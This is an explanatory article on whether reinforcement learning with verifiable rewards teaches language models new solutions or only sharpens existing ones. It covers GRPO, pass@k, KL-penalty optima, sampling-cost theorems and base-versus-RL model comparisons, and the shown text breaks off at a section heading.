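# Does on-policy reinforcement learning teach language models new solutions or only redistribute probability over existing ones?

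## What reinforcement learning does to a language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers apply RL after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large corpus. RL has driven much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them new solutions. An answer that the model never samples can't be rewarded, so RL may only make the model more likely to give good answers that it already gave occasionally. Yet some trained models solve problems that the original model fails hundreds or thousands of times in a row.

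### One step of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Sampling draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its tokens:

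π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over answers, which the RL literature calls the policy. The probabilities sum to one, so training that makes some answers more likely makes others less likely.

The dispute centres on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the name. The reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks an answer and usually returns 1 or 0. For a mathematics problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs tests on the code. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. A solution with faulty reasoning therefore gets the full reward if it happens to end in the right number.

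Each step of RLVR samples several complete answers (rollouts) to each prompt in a batch, runs the verifier on them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable. The next step samples from the adjusted model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 10,400 such steps in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. Other runs start from a model that has already been fine-tuned or trained to imitate a stronger model. For those runs, a claim about what RL added depends on whether the final model is compared with the base model or with the model RL started from.

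The quantity that RLVR maximises is the expected reward,

J = E[ r(x, y) ],

where x comes from the training prompts and y from the model itself. With rewards of 1 and 0 this is simply the share of problems that the model gets right on a single attempt. Nothing in the formula pays for solving a wider range of problems when the model has many attempts. Training follows the gradient of J with respect to the parameters, the policy gradient, which in one line is

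∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make answer y more probable, and the advantage, A, is the weight on that move. In the simplest version, A is the reward. Most algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, roughly the model's average reward on that prompt. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, makes its estimate less noisy, and gives below-average answers a negative weight.

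Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of the results in this dispute, takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network of about the same size to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

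If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65, so a rare success changes the parameters more than a common one. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the verifier's result on that prompt has no effect on the model.

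Two other methods keep the model from changing too fast. Clipping caps the gain from moving any token's probability far from its value at sampling time. A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the starting model. Developers set the penalty's strength with a coefficient β. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 for R1-Zero, so the penalty can hold the model close to the reference model or constrain it only very loosely.

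The policy gradient averages over answers sampled from the current model, which makes the method on-policy. Imitation methods use the same ∇ log π term with different answers and weights. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that people have selected and gives each a weight of 1. Rejection fine-tuning samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and imitates the rest. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of rejection fine-tuning on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The first sampled answers from the fixed starting model, and the second sampled them from the model as it changed during training. They performed about equally early on, when their samples were still similar, but the second performed clearly better later. Each update in on-policy training changes what the model samples next, so training is not confined to the answers that were common at the start.

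Large runs are only roughly on-policy. Some processors generate answers while others update the parameters, and *Tulu 3* always trained on the second most recent batch of answers, which a slightly older copy of the model had written.

### Counting the problems a model can solve

Researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it once in fifty tries. Accuracy on one attempt cannot show this difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) used pass@k to measure Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

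If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nobody observes p directly. The obvious shortcut is to estimate p from a batch of samples and put the estimate into the formula, but that gives a value too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones and compute

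pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 comes out at 0.5, whereas the shortcut gives 0.44. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

The result also depends on temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before sampling. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8, since varied answers help when only one has to be right.

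A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that the pass@k curve therefore depends on how success is spread across the problems, and that two models' curves can cross. For example, suppose that a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and that the starting model solves each 5% of the time. If the model solves A 90% of the time and B 0.01% of the time after RL, the curves for the two models cross.

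| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting model, average pass@k | After RL, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |
| 256 | about 100% | 51% |
| 30,000 | about 100% | 98% |

On a single attempt, the trained model is nine times as accurate as the starting model. From the fourteenth attempt on, it is behind, because it now solves B very rarely, while the starting model eventually solves both problems. Wang and colleagues explain the crossing curves of real models in the same way, saying that RL pushes the success rate towards 100% on some problems and lowers it on others. The trained model is therefore better for someone who wants one reliable answer, and the starting model is better for someone who has a verifier and can draw 256 samples. The last row of the table shows that the trained model can still solve B, but only with more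 samples than almost anyone would draw.

Researchers usually use these curves to test what RL has done. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training search agents with RL, describes the test using the best score among k attempts. If RL only sharpens the model, the score should rise at k = 1 and stay roughly the same at large k. If RL teaches new capabilities, the score should rise at every k. The curve for the invented benchmark above fits neither description, since it rises at one end and falls at the other.

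### Where the question came from

The expectation that RL would find new solutions comes from games. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) recall that programs trained by RL on Atari games and Go discovered new strategies and surpassed human play. In their slides for NeurIPS 2025, they single out the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo and ask whether language models have had an "AlphaGo moment" yet. The analogy is loose because the space of possible action sequences is much larger for a language model, about 10 to the power 10,000 compared with 10 to the power 768 for Go by the slides' estimate, and because pretraining strongly biases how the model searches it.

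*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) gave an early sign that language models might behave differently. Its developers compared their model before and after RL on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. RL raised the accuracy of majority voting, in which the model answers K times and the most common answer counts, but it did not raise pass@K. This can happen when, for example, 30% of a model's samples give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong answer. A large vote will then pick the wrong answer, although the right one is nearly always among the samples. If RL raises the share of right answers to 60%, the vote will pick the right answer, but pass@K will barely change because it was already near its maximum. The developers concluded that RL had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce and had not improved its "fundamental capabilities".

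That run differs from present practice and is best treated as the origin of a hypothesis. A learned reward model scored the answers, so the run was not strictly RLVR. RL also began from a fine-tuned model and reused questions from the fine-tuning data. The developers suspected that this reuse, together with plain sampling, might explain why only the majority vote improved.

The dispute began in earnest in April 2025, when Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when both are allowed many attempts per problem. In their slides, they limit this finding to current RLVR in the open-source community. On the redistribution view, also called sharpening, RL raises the probability of solutions that the starting model already samples at a realistic rate, and the trained model cannot go beyond what the starting model could reach. On the discovery view, RL can train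 a model to reliably produce some solutions that the starting model does not produce within a large, stated number of attempts.

### What counts as a new solution

Both camps speak of new solutions, but they don't always mean the same thing. On the strictest definition, a solution is new if the starting model gave it a probability of zero, and almost no solution meets that test. The exponential in the softmax is always positive, so a model gives some positive probability to every finite answer that its generation rules permit, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. In this sense GPT-2, a small model from 2019, already "contains" every proof short enough to fit in its context window. Exact zeros arise mainly from sampling. A common setting keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability and discards the rest. The same model can therefore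 have no chance of producing a solution under one evaluation setting and a small chance under another.

A more useful definition counts a solution as new if the starting model does not produce it within a stated number of samples. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) call the strict mathematical test too weak and propose a similar standard based on "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce with finite sampling and computation. They concede that this set has no unique measure and depends on the model, the sampling method, and how much sampling and computation is allowed.

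A claim that a model cannot solve a problem is stronger when the model has failed more attempts. If a model fails all n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 3/n. Wang and colleagues classify a problem as beyond a model after 128 failures, which leaves room for a success rate of up to 2.3%. Wu and colleagues sample some tasks up to 16,384 times. If every attempt failed, the bound would be near 0.02%, more than a hundred times lower.

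A third reading concerns the method a model uses to reach an answer. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ask whether RL builds new reasoning procedures or reweights behaviour already latent in the base model. They trained a small model on an artificial system of symbol-rewriting rules in which they could check every step, including single steps that combined several permitted moves and never appeared in pretraining. It is much harder to tell whether a method is new in ordinary language models, because an unfamiliar method may have been absent before RL, rare, or present somewhere in the pretraining data. Pass@k cannot resolve this, since a model might switch to a new method on problems it already solved by an old one, and its score would stay the same.

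Much of the dispute comes from mixing these readings. On-policy RL cannot reward an answer of probability zero, but this excludes very little because almost no answer has probability zero. The claim that the trained model's solutions "already exist" in the base model is trivial unless it limits the number of samples drawn from that model, which makes it a substantial finding. Yue and colleagues set the limit at 128 to 1,024 samples, so showing that the starting model failed 128 times in a row only partly answers them.

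An example from Wang and colleagues shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose a problem takes five steps, each step succeeds independently, and the starting model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time. If RL raises every step to 70%, the success rate becomes about 17%. If a solution counts as new when the starting model fails to find it in 128 samples, this one is probably new, because the starting model has roughly a 73% chance of failing every time. With 1,024 samples it is probably not new, because the starting model has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. In both cases, the trained model carries out the same five steps as the starting model, but more reliably.

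## What on-policy sampling can and cannot reach

A GRPO group teaches the model nothing when all its rollouts earn the same reward. How often this happens depends on the model's success rate on the problem, p, and on the size of the group, G. All the rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ and all succeed with probability pᴳ, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

With eight rollouts per group, the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers is about 57% if the model solves the problem 10% of the time, but 0.08% if it does so 0.01% of the time. At the lower rate, only one group in 1,250 gives the model anything to learn from. Very easy problems also produce few such groups, only 8% when the model solves the problem 99% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems the current model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

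Larger groups do little to help when correct rollouts are this rare. If each rollout has a 0.01% chance of being correct, raising the group size from eight to 64 raises the chance of getting both correct and incorrect rollouts from 0.08% to 0.64%. But it also takes eight times as many rollouts, so the expected number of successes per rollout stays the same. A larger group does give a rare success a larger advantage. A single correct rollout in a group of G gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64.

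Nor is the difficulty peculiar to GRPO. Averaged over everything the model might sample, the gradient of the success rate is

∇p = p · E[ ∇ log π(y | x) | y is correct ],

so the expected push towards correct answers shrinks in proportion to p. An algorithm with a different baseline could still penalise the failed rollouts and make those particular wrong answers less likely. But the probability it takes from them would spread over all the other answers, and on a hard problem nearly all of those are wrong too.

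A softmax model gives almost no answer a probability of exactly zero, so the limit in practice is how many rollouts can be sampled. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the first success takes 1/p rollouts on average. This number grows quickly with the length of the solution because token probabilities multiply. If a solution depends on 100 tokens and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the solution about once in 5 billion attempts.

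A training run makes far fewer attempts than that. Suppose it makes 20 passes through the training problems and samples eight rollouts per problem on each pass, for a total of 160 attempts at each problem. If the success rate on a problem stays at 0.01%, there is a 98% chance that all 160 attempts will fail.

### Where a KL penalty stops

A KL penalty sets a separate limit, which would apply even if sampling were free. For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

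E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model, here the starting model, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from π. The KL term is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. To find the best possible π, define a new distribution

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

in which Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this definition gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z. Put that expression in place of r, and the objective becomes

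β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore the starting distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then normalised.

With rewards of 1 and 0, every correct answer gets the same multiplier, e^(1/β), and a starting success rate of p becomes

p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β)).

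At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000. At the optimum, a success rate of 0.1% rises to about 96%, a rate of about one in 22,000 rises to 50%, and a rate of one in 100 million rises only to about 0.02%.

Training that only reweights the starting model's own answers could produce reliable success on a problem that the model had failed thousands of times. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row leave a 95% upper bound of about 0.037% on the starting model's success rate. At β = 0.1, the formula turns a success rate of 0.037% into 89%.

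Wu and colleagues work out other consequences of the common multiplier. The ideal update preserves the proportions among correct answers. If 99% of a model's correct solutions to a problem use algebra and 1% use geometry, the split is still 99 to 1 at the optimum. Because the success rate never falls, pass@k cannot fall at any k. The update can also make the model's output more varied. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, a multiplier of 9 on the right answer brings each to 50% after renormalizing.

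The KL-regularised optimum therefore does not produce curves like those in the invented benchmark, where the trained model falls behind at large k. Such curves must come from features of real training that the calculation ignores. The calculation treats every problem separately and assumes that the model can adopt any distribution over answers, whereas real training uses a finite number of samples and adjusts one set of parameters shared by all problems.

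The formula also describes only the endpoint of training, not whether training can reach it. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04, which makes the multiplier about 72 billion. A problem solved once in 100 million attempts before training then has an optimal success rate of 99.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001, which gives a multiplier with more than 400 digits. These figures are rough because GRPO rescales the rewards before weighing them against the penalty, but they show that a weak penalty rules out almost nothing. The model still has to find a correct answer by sampling.

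| Starting success rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Average rollouts to first success | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 10 | over 99.9% | about 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 | 96% | about 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 10,000 | 69% | about 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000008% | 100 million | 0.02% | 99.9% |

### The price of a hidden answer

Could a cleverer algorithm find rare answers without paying for all those samples? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs: the number of times a learner asks for a reward, and the number of times it draws an answer from a model. They measure the starting model's usefulness by a coverage coefficient,

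C = the largest value of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y,

where π\* is again the KL-regularised optimum. Informally, C is the number of answers one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance. For a single problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, C is about 960 when the starting success rate is 0.1%, close to the 1,000 rollouts in the table. For the one-in-100-million problem, C is only about 22,000. The penalty caps it at e^(1/β), because the optimum itself then succeeds just 0.02% of the time and so asks for very little.

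Foster and colleagues prove that a learner that queries rewards for fewer than an eighth of all possible answers must draw at least on the order of C samples, or on the order of a cap that depends on the penalty, if that is smaller. Because every sample takes computation, this also sets a lower bound on the running time. The bound holds even if the learner can choose the parameters and sample from any model in the class it is training.

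The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden answer that earns a high reward. The starting model gives this answer very little probability, and so do the other models in the class unless their parameters point in almost exactly the right direction. A learner must either guess parameters, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of features, or keep sampling from the starting model until the answer appears.

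However, Foster and colleagues construct an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose number of reward queries does not depend on C. It draws many pairs of answers from the starting model but queries their rewards only when the two answers differ in a way that earlier queries have not covered. It uses these rewards to estimate how good an answer is likely to be, then draws more candidates from the starting model and accepts or discards them according to the estimate. This saves a lot of time when a person has to grade each answer or a proof checker runs slowly. In RLVR on mathematics problems, where the verifier compares one final answer with another, generating the text usually takes more compute than checking it, and SpannerSampling does not reduce the amount of text generated.

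Ordinary on-policy training does not achieve even this reduction in reward queries. Online DPO, which trains on pairs of answers from the current model, needs on the order of C reward queries, up to the same kind of cap, according to an earlier result that Foster and colleagues cite. They also prove a more general limit, assuming a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. A learner that explores only by sampling from models in the class it is training cannot in general keep both its reward queries and its running time within reasonable bounds. This limit applies to on-policy RL, which explores this way, but not to SpannerSampling, because SpannerSampling filters what it samples.

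### The base-model barrier

A single prompt with a hidden answer is a severe test because there is nothing else to learn from. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a population of prompts that one set of parameters can solve. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens, from a vocabulary of k tokens, and the outcome reward is 1 only if the entire response matches. A fixed list of features describes each possible next token, and the model learns weights for those features. The main assumption is that some set of weights scores the correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ, on every prompt, provided that the tokens before it are correct.

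Policy gradient works well in this setting on prompts that the starting model can already solve now and then. Suppose that the policy generating the training samples gives the correct response a probability of at least α throughout training. Then the number of steps needed to bring the expected success rate on those prompts to 1 − ε is roughly

1 / (α · γ² · ε),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a correction for the share of prompts that meet the condition. Halving α doubles the cost. A starting likelihood of 1% therefore costs about a hundred times as much as one near 100%, which a large run might well afford. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood non-trivial as long as it shrinks no faster than a polynomial in the length N. Uniform guessing does far worse, since it finds the correct response with probability 1/kᴺ. For 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, that is about 1 in 10¹⁹³.

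Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe the difficulty with the remaining prompts using the likelihood quantile. They rank prompts by the probability that the starting model gives to the correct response, and the quantile is the probability a fraction ε of the way up from the bottom. If the quantile at 5% is one in a million, RL has to make progress on prompts at about that level to bring the overall error below 5%. This requires on the order of a million divided by γ² reward queries. If the starting model is no better than a random guesser on those prompts, the number is on the order of kᴺ.

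In the worst case, no algorithm does better with outcome rewards, even without policy gradients. Better pretraining does not remove the barrier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that standard supervised training on n labelled examples reaches an error of about 1/(γ²n) without any RL. For error targets much below that level, there are problem distributions on which every pretraining method of this kind leaves the likelihood quantile at the level of random guessing. So unless pretraining has already nearly met the target, RL may face an exponential search.

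These theorems allow the learner to mix samples from the starting model with uniformly random responses, which on-policy RL does not do. For strictly on-policy RL, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a weaker guarantee. If the starting model's average success rate is 40%, training brings the success rate close to 100% on at least just under 40% of prompts, in a manageable number of steps. This guaranteed result amounts to redistribution, because the average success rate stays at about 40% but is concentrated on fewer prompts. Training could do better than this minimum, however, and the proof does not identify which prompts improve.

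They also simulated on-policy training on 32 clusters of prompts, with the same response length (128) and vocabulary size (32) as in the calculation above. After pretraining, the likelihood of the correct response was below one in a trillion for 4 of the 32 clusters. Over 4,000 steps of policy gradient with outcome rewards, those four stayed at zero, while clusters with a higher starting likelihood improved. This is expected, because each cluster supplied about 128,000 samples in total, so the chance of even one success in a given cluster among the four was well under one in a million. Training on the other clusters could not help much in this simulation, because the vectors representing the clusters were almost perpendicular, so learning one cluster taught the model little about another.

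Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's evidence from real language models is weaker. They drew 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open base model, and from Qwen3-8B, its post-trained version. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile except among the hardest problems, where both models scored zero. They read this as a sign that post-training did not extend the base model's reach. However, 64 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 4.6%, which is well within the range where RL can learn. The quantiles also compare the two models' worst results, which may come from different problems.

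### Rewards for intermediate steps

The number of reward queries grows exponentially with response length because the learner gets no feedback until the response is complete. With the process reward that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse, the learner can check after each token whether the response is still correct. It can then search one position at a time, trying tokens until one passes. For a response of 20 tokens, each a digit, a learner that guesses whole responses has 10²⁰ possibilities to search, while one that gets feedback after every digit needs about 200 checks. In general, for a response of N tokens with k options each, the process reward reduces the number of reward queries in the worst case from the order of (kᴺ + 1/ε)/γ² to the order of (Nk + 1/ε)/γ².

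Process rewards also require less of the starting model, because learning depends on the lowest probability that the model gives to any correct next token when everything before it is right, rather than on the probability of the whole response. For the solution with 100 decisive tokens at 80% each, that lowest probability is 80%, while the probability of the whole response was one in 5 billion. In the simulation, process rewards raised the average likelihood over the four clusters that outcome rewards had left at zero.

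All this assumes a process reward that is accurate at every token. Such a reward is easy to define when only one response is correct. In a real proof, many different openings can lead to the result, and a writer can correct a mistake two lines later. A process reward for real problems therefore has to estimate whether a partial solution is promising, and training will follow wrong estimates as readily as correct ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn such a reward efficiently. They also note that, in their theory, combining supervised pretraining with process rewards does not outperform well-tuned supervised training on the same number of labelled examples.

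Step-by-step rewards may not be necessary. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that uses rewards only on complete answers, yet its running time depends on a token-level version of the coverage coefficient, which can be far smaller than the ordinary one. If the optimal policy at most doubles the probability of each token, the token-level coefficient is at most 2, but over H tokens the ordinary coefficient can reach 2ᴴ. The algorithm needs to restart generation from partial answers it has already visited. It also needs the optimal policy to have a simple token-by-token form in the model's existing features, an assumption that does not hold in general. Foster and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and its running-time bounds are considerably worse in other respects.

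### What fixed features leave out

Both papers analyse linear models, in which the network that turns text into features stays frozen and only a final layer of weights learns. RL on language models usually trains the other layers too, so training on one set of problems can change how the network represents another. Two problems that the starting model represents as unrelated might come to share an internal feature, and progress on one would then carry over to the other. A theory with frozen features cannot describe this, yet it is one of the main ways a network might get past a barrier that its starting state seems to impose.

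How much this matters in practice is unsettled. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning a large network behaves much like adjusting weights on fixed features, and they call the extension to general nonlinear models perhaps the most important question their work leaves open. Hard cases remain when more layers are trained, because a more flexible class of models can still contain the linear ones. But a worst-case theorem shows only that hard cases exist. Whether mathematics and programming problems resemble them depends on whether a model can learn anything about the missing answer from the rest of the training data.

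### From one update to a whole run

The figures so far use the starting model as a fixed baseline, but on-policy training keeps changing the model that generates the samples. The KL limit can change too, because some long runs, such as the ProRL recipe that Wu and colleagues evaluate, periodically replace the reference model with the current one, and the multiplier then applies again. At β = 0.1, a model that starts with a success rate of one in 100 million has an optimum of 0.02%. If training reached that optimum and then reset the reference, the new optimum would be about 83%. But the model would still have to find correct answers to learn from, and at the start it would need an average of 100 million rollouts to find the first.

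What can bring that number down is training on other problems. An update on one prompt changes the parameters, and the parameters determine the answers to every prompt. After a small step of size η on answer y to prompt x, with advantage A, the log-probability of some other answer y′ to another prompt x′ changes by approximately

η · A · ⟨ ∇ log π(y | x), ∇ log π(y′ | x′) ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two directions agree. If the parameter changes that favour a good answer to an easy problem also favour the right answer to a hard one, the hard problem becomes easier, even though the model has never solved it and its own groups have contributed nothing. If the directions are perpendicular, nothing carries over, which was nearly the situation in the simulation with 32 clusters. If they conflict, the hard problem becomes harder still.

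Suppose a problem takes two steps and the starting model gets each right 1% of the time. It then gets both right 0.01% of the time, and about one in 1,250 groups of eight rollouts is mixed, meaning it contains both successes and failures. Easier problems that need only one of the steps can get training started, because the model solves each of them 1% of the time and about 8% of their groups are mixed. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, and the model performs each step as well in combination as alone, its success rate on the two-step problem becomes 81%. About four in five groups on that problem are then mixed, so the model can continue learning from it directly.

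Training on easier problems reduces the number of attempts needed in the same way that process rewards do. Searching for both steps at once takes 10,000 attempts on average, while searching for them separately takes 100 for each. With three such steps, the numbers are a million and about 300. Easier problems give the model feedback on which part it got right, much as a check on each step would, but they need only an ordinary outcome verifier. Experiments with easier problems or partial credit test this reasoning.

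The example also shows how a training run can discover a solution even though each update only redistributes probability, because later updates use samples from a model that earlier updates have changed. The starting model has a 90% chance of failing the two-step problem in all of 1,024 samples, so on that budget the trained model's 81% success rate would most likely count as discovery. Yet every update raised the probability of something that the current model had sampled and that had passed the verifier.

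For this to work, the skill has to carry over from the easy problems to the hard one. A model that has learned a step in short, uniform exercises may perform it less well in the middle of a longer solution, where the wording differs and the input includes its own earlier work. If each of the two steps succeeds 90% of the time alone but only 30% of the time inside the longer problem, the model completes both 9% of the time instead of 81%. That is still 900 times the starting rate and ample for further training. Learning the second step must also not undo the first, which can happen because both use the same parameters.

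The model also has to combine the steps. The 81% figure assumes that it always recognises that the problem needs these two steps in this order. If it chooses that plan only 1% of the time, the success rate falls to 0.8%. About 6% of groups would still contain both successes and failures, so rewards on the hard problem itself could teach the model to choose the plan more often. Without the practice on easier problems, the same model would have succeeded about once in a million attempts.

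Finally, for easier problems to lead to a hard one, the model must solve each of them often enough, when it reaches that problem, to produce groups with both correct and incorrect attempts. The easier problems together must also cover everything the hard one requires. If a solution depends on a step that the starting model takes once in a billion attempts, and no easier problem makes that step more likely, practising the other steps will not make the solution likely enough to sample.

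## Evidence for redistribution from repeated sampling

How often training on some problems enables a model to solve others depends on the model and its training data, so it has to be measured rather than derived from theory. Researchers who hold the redistribution view sample hundreds or thousands of answers for each problem from a model before and after RL, then compare which problems it solves at least once.

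The claim that started the dispute is narrower than many later accounts of it. Yue and colleagues claim that in the runs they examined, RL did little more than turn occasional successes into frequent ones. On the question-and-answer page for their paper, they deny saying that RL can never take a model beyond its base model, and they don't rule out that larger models and more training data would change the outcome. They attribute their result to pretraining, which they say both helps and confines RL. Pretraining makes sensible answers likely enough to be rewarded. But they argue that an answer that departs from the pretrained patterns is nearly always nonsense, so it fails the verifier and training pushes the model back towards those patterns.

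Yue and colleagues roughly estimate that if the base model gives a correct answer once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, RL might find it with millions of samples. They think this is extremely unlikely if the rate is one in 10 billion. RL might therefore find solutions that a test with 1,024 samples would usually miss, since a model with a one-in-100,000 chance of success fails all 1,024 attempts 99% of the time. The finding that RL rarely made such solutions reliable applies only to existing training runs.

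### Crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions that SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project, had trained using GRPO. The training used GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only correctness. The six benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems. For programming and questions about images, open projects usually start RL from a fine-tuned model, so Yue and colleagues used that model as the baseline.

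Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and mathematics answers could run to 16,384 tokens. Each model generated 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two small competition sets.

On all six mathematics benchmarks, the RL-trained model led on one attempt, but the base model overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts, which is roughly 24 questions. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL-trained models with stronger results on AIME 2024, led their base models by nearly 30 points on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts.

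The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Even the coding model DeepCoder-14B, whose starting model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell behind that starting model. The starting model also overtook the trained one in the visual tasks. In their slides, Yue and colleagues report that the conclusion held in a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a near-frontier model trained purely with RLVR.

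*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) later found similar behaviour in ordinary RLVR, which it compared with its proposed training schedule. Ordinary RLVR's gains at large k were limited, and its pass@256 sometimes fell below the base model's.

### The same problems, solved more often

Yue and colleagues also looked at success rates on individual problems. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B solved more of the Minerva problems nearly every time and fewer of them 10% or 20% of the time. The number of problems it never solved also increased.

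The starting models also solved nearly every problem that the RL-trained models solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20. Both solved 19 of the same problems, so RL training gained one problem and lost four.

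Apparent exceptions can disappear when the starting model gets more attempts. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported that its RL-trained model solved four AIME 2024 problems that the starting model failed in 64 samples. When Yue and colleagues drew more samples from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. RL still made a practical difference on that last problem, since few users could draw and check thousands of samples.

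Training length also matters. In a controlled run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
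| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Accuracy on the test problems rose by only about 3 points, while pass@256 on them fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Most of the loss in coverage therefore came after most of the gain in test accuracy. On a third set, MATH500, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% before falling to 95.4%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that pass@256 can fall even when the model solves some new problems.

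### Would the base model have written these answers?

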